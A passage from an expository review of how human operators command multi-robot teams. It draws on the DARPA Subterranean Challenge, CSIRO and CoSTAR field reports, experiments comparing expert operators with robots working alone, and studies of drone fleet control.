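Teams that run real robots have mostly let software assign tasks but kept a way for the operator to command a particular robot. Some have used that option heavily. In the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, the operator of one leading team directly controlled one of his four ground robots for 72 percent of its running time.

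The challenge sent robots into tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one person could command each team's robots. A team scored a point when its operator reported an object's type correctly and its position to within 5 meters. The main run of the final lasted 60 minutes. Radio works badly underground, so the operator often could not reach a robot.

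### From waypoints to automatic task allocation

Team CSIRO Data61, a collaboration between the Australian research agency CSIRO, the drone company Emesent and Georgia Tech, changed its approach at almost every event. The last row of the table comes from *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* (Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022), and the other rows come from *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021).

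| Event | Main commands | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Integration exercise, April 2019 | Waypoints for each robot | Commanding robots by hand added to an already heavy workload |
| Tunnel Circuit, August 2019 | Waypoints, or automatic exploration by a single robot | Operators tended to prefer waypoints |
| Urban Circuit, February 2020 | A place to start, then automatic exploration | Robots worked alone for long periods but bunched together |
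| The team's own cave event, September 2020 | Tasks and priority regions, with automatic allocation | The operator helped stuck robots and set priorities |
| Final, September 2021 | The same, plus assigning a task to a named robot | The operator used every level of control |

According to Hudson and colleagues, the operators preferred waypoints in August 2019 because waypoints had been tested more and there had been little time to train with automatic exploration. Six months later, the operators mainly used automatic exploration, which accounted for most of the distance traveled and most of the objects found. Some of the demand for vehicle-level controls such as waypoints may therefore be a preference for whatever the operator has practiced.

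Unreliable radio contact also pushed the team toward automation. At the Urban Circuit, some robots were out of contact for up to ten minutes and couldn't receive the operator's orders. Other teams faced the same problem. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes an "autonomy-first" approach in which each robot could work without human intervention. According to Hudson and colleagues, Team Pluto let its operator plan a sequence of turns in advance for junctions that nobody had seen yet, so that different robots would explore different branches. This gave the operator a form of vehicle-level control that still worked after the radio link failed.

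For the cave event, the CSIRO team adapted the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which OPS-USERS had also used. Much like the MIT participants, the team's operator could place a task on the map, but the robots allocated it among themselves. To reserve a task for one robot, he had to draw a three-dimensional region around the task, set a priority and restrict the region to that robot.

Hudson and colleagues call these regions flexible and powerful but difficult to use. They report that operators often wanted to assign tasks directly to specific robots without creating a region. By the final, an operator could right-click a task and assign it to a robot, even if another robot was already carrying it out.

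This is the closest match in the field to the comments that Clare collected. People who knew their system well and worked with a similar scheduler also resorted to a roundabout method and wanted a direct one. Hudson and colleagues don't report how many operators asked for it or how often, so their account confirms that the wish exists outside the laboratory but doesn't help estimate how common it is.

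### How the operator could steer the allocation

The robots generated most of the tasks in the final as they discovered unexplored places. The operator could add others, such as driving to a location or dropping a radio relay. Each task had a priority level and a reward, which was lower the longer a robot would need to complete the task. Robots always did higher-priority tasks first, regardless of reward.

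With priority levels, the operator did not have to guess how large a bonus would change the schedule, because distance could not outweigh a higher priority. The drawback is that a minor task far away comes before a valuable one nearby if the operator gave the minor task a higher priority.

He could also change the priority of many tasks at once by region. One kind of region covered a fixed volume, which suited places already on the map. The other covered a spot and everything the robots might find beyond it, which suited a tunnel of unknown length. He could apply either kind to the whole team or only to selected robots, so the same tool gave him both goal-level and vehicle-level control.

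The operator could click on a task to see which robot had it, that robot's bid and the task's priority. OPS-USERS had shown its operators much less about the allocation. Chen and colleagues still wanted to add a display explaining why a robot had or had not selected a task, because the operator had to guess. Robots also sometimes chose tasks he had not intended when his region did not cover the whole area he had in mind.

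### What the operator did in the final

The team sent in two tracked robots, Rat and Bear, and two four-legged ones, Bluey and Bingo. Its two drones were not part of the task allocation. Chen and colleagues give the share of each ground robot's running time at three levels of control:

| Robot | Default tasks, no intervention | Guided by the operator's tasks and priorities | Waypoint commands or remote driving |
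|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| Bluey (four-legged) | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Bingo (four-legged) | 11% | 73% | 17% |

On average, without weighting for how long each one ran, the four robots spent 26 percent of their time on default tasks, 41 percent on guided work and 33 percent on direct commands. Guided work combines tasks that the operator assigned to a particular robot with tasks whose priority he had changed through a region, so commands to an individual robot account for between 33 and 74 percent of the time. One order can keep a robot busy for many minutes, so these percentages don't show how the number of orders was divided.

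The operator took over for specific reasons. In the preliminary runs, four-legged robots had fallen on railway tracks, so at the start he used waypoints to keep Bluey away from the tracks. After about 20 minutes the team lost contact with Bingo, and later with Bluey. The robots' finds could score only once the data reached the base station, so he used waypoints to send Bear after them as a mobile relay, dropping radio relays on the way.

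He knew the tracks from earlier runs, and recovering the data required a plan involving several robots. Reasons like these make vehicle-level control useful in real missions, and they were largely missing from the MIT simulator. They also explain why Bear's 72 percent is a poor guide to a mission in which nothing goes wrong.

The team scored its last object with 25 seconds left, after Bear had regained contact with Bluey. But intervening also had a drawback. By the end of the run, the operator was so busy that he had difficulty locating three other finds, a gas source and two phones, and the team did not report them. The team tied for the highest score and came second on the tie-breaker, the time of the last find.

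Goal-level control also worked well when the operator had only a hunch. He suspected a large unexplored area lay to Bear's right, so he lowered the priority of everything to the left and raised that of everything to the right. Bear went right and later found a large cave. He didn't have to choose Bear's route or keep in contact with it all the way.

After the event, the operator told the team that the interface was effective and that he had not felt limited when working at a high level. This is one person's opinion of his own team's system, reported by the people who built it. He also had every lower level of control available and could take over a robot at any time, so he had less reason to feel limited by goal-level commands than an operator without that option.

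### Experts compared with robots on their own

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested how much the operator contributed. They ran 12 missions of 30 minutes at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, each with three or four of the same types of ground robot and 16 hidden objects. In half of the missions the operator could intervene as he liked, and in the other half he only confirmed the objects the robots detected. The two operators were experts with about 100 runs each, whereas most MIT participants had less than an hour of training.

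| Measure | With an operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered, all missions | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

The operators improved the search by about 11 percent on both main measures. A rough test of 90 against 81 gives p ≈ 0.06 if every object counts as an independent trial, but the evidence is weaker than that because one stuck robot can miss several objects at once. Results with and without operators were similar when the course caused no special trouble, and in one pair of missions the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner. Operators helped most clearly on a course where an added obstacle left only a narrow gap that the robots failed to get through on their own.

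The operators were slower to look at new detections when they were also directing robots, and they rated the work as more demanding. A designer who adds vehicle-level commands should expect these two tasks to compete for attention in the same way.

In the missions with an operator, the robots spent 70 percent of the time in "directed autonomy", where the operator influenced what they did but they carried it out themselves. They spent another 12 percent on fully autonomous tasks. Operators drove robots by remote control for only about two minutes per mission. Operators intervened to send robots to promising areas first and to get them through places where they were likely to fail.

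Directed autonomy again covers both assigning a task to a named robot and changing the priorities of a region, so the 70 percent can't be divided between vehicle-level and goal-level control. The experiment compares missions with an operator to missions without one. Comparing the two levels of control would have required running some missions with an interface that had no commands for individual robots.

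After watching the robots work alone, the operators reported more trust in them and a higher opinion of their abilities. But they said the robots' behavior was not always transparent or understandable, even after successful missions. The operators had about 100 hours of experience, so training alone is unlikely to remove the complaint that much of the scheduler's reasoning is hidden, although experts may be less troubled by it.

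### An assistant that schedules the operator

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, automated the scheduling of its operator's own work. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant called Copilot that planned the steps for preparing and launching each robot. At earlier events, a member of the support crew read these steps to the operator from a paper checklist. The organizers then cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, and the team wanted software to take over that job.

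The first version of Copilot gave the operator less to remember but more to click. She had to start most tasks, do part of each by hand and confirm the result. The team tested it only in realistic cave simulations and in practice missions with one robot. The simulation could handle two robots in real time, or three at reduced speed. When the team connected Copilot to several real robots, loose cables and sensors that failed to start disrupted the planned timing, and the task list became too long to use easily.

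The team then automated many of the steps. A mission with four robots involved about 60 tasks during setup and launch, and the new planner recalculated their order about every 1.5 seconds. If a task failed, Copilot retried it several times before reporting the problem. If no plan could meet all the deadlines, it relaxed some of them and, in critical cases, notified the operator. She still had to approve sending each robot into the course.

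CoSTAR used this version in all three of its runs at the final. Kaufmann and colleagues report less overhead and more time for exploring in these runs than in the Urban Circuit. The interface, the assistant and the crew size all changed between the two events, so the comparison can't isolate what Copilot contributed.

Copilot's designers left open whether the operator should command the whole team or individual robots. They based the interface partly on strategy games, in which a good player switches quickly between the overall plan and a single unit in trouble. An assistant that takes over routine checks gives the operator more time for both.

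### Larger fleets and fewer individual commands

With more vehicles, operators have less time for each one. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of a city center, where simulated drones inspected five buildings. They could leave a drone on automatic, give it a new route or fly it by hand. Each pilot completed seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

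| Measure (average) | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Pilots intervened more by hand with 5 drones and relied more on the automation with 15. One explained that with a small fleet he changed routes so that the drones finished the smaller buildings first, but with a large fleet he concentrated on keeping every drone safe. If this holds more widely, operators control individual vehicles to improve the plan when they have time to spare, and otherwise only to deal with emergencies.

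The drop in points per drone is less worrying because there were only 532 inspection points. If each point counts once, 15 drones could have covered at most 35.5 each on average. The fleet also covered more points in total with 15 drones (about 480) than with 10 (about 380). The limited number of points doesn't explain the decline in awareness, although six pilots are too few for the exact numbers to be reliable.

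Unlike the others, one pilot placed waypoints before takeoff in the session with 15 drones, because he expected trouble if he left everything to the software. Another wanted the buildings divided into smaller regions to make assigning drones easier. Two suggested putting drones into groups and commanding each group. These requests suggest a level of control between controlling the whole team and controlling a single vehicle, where an operator could assign three drones to one building and let them divide up its walls.

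The drones in this study were simulated, and the pilots inspected buildings following a prepared plan. Xu and colleagues note that real flights would bring radio delays and higher stakes, and that their results may not apply to search and rescue or to tracking moving targets.

DARPA's OFFSET program worked toward swarms of up to 250 robots, and in the field one commander has supervised about a hundred vehicles by choosing plays and making minor adjustments. At 20 seconds per order, giving each of a hundred vehicles a single command would take 33 minutes. According to Xu and colleagues, a virtual-reality interface for such swarms called I3 lets operators plan for the whole fleet, but they must leave the mission view to control a single vehicle.

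The U.S. prize challenge for plain-language orders also favors orders that state a goal over orders that name vehicles. It announces what commanders want but does not demonstrate that one person can direct a fleet this way in combat.

Simulated teams have reached similar sizes. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's control software, which has coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. The human sets the intent and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. This is weaker evidence about operators than the Subterranean Challenge, where four real ground robots were enough to keep one person fully occupied, because the aircraft were simulated and the developers were reporting on their own product.

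In the United States, Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations forbids anyone to act as remote pilot in command of more than one small civil uncrewed aircraft at a time, although the Federal Aviation Administration can grant waivers. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which people would mostly supervise automated flights.
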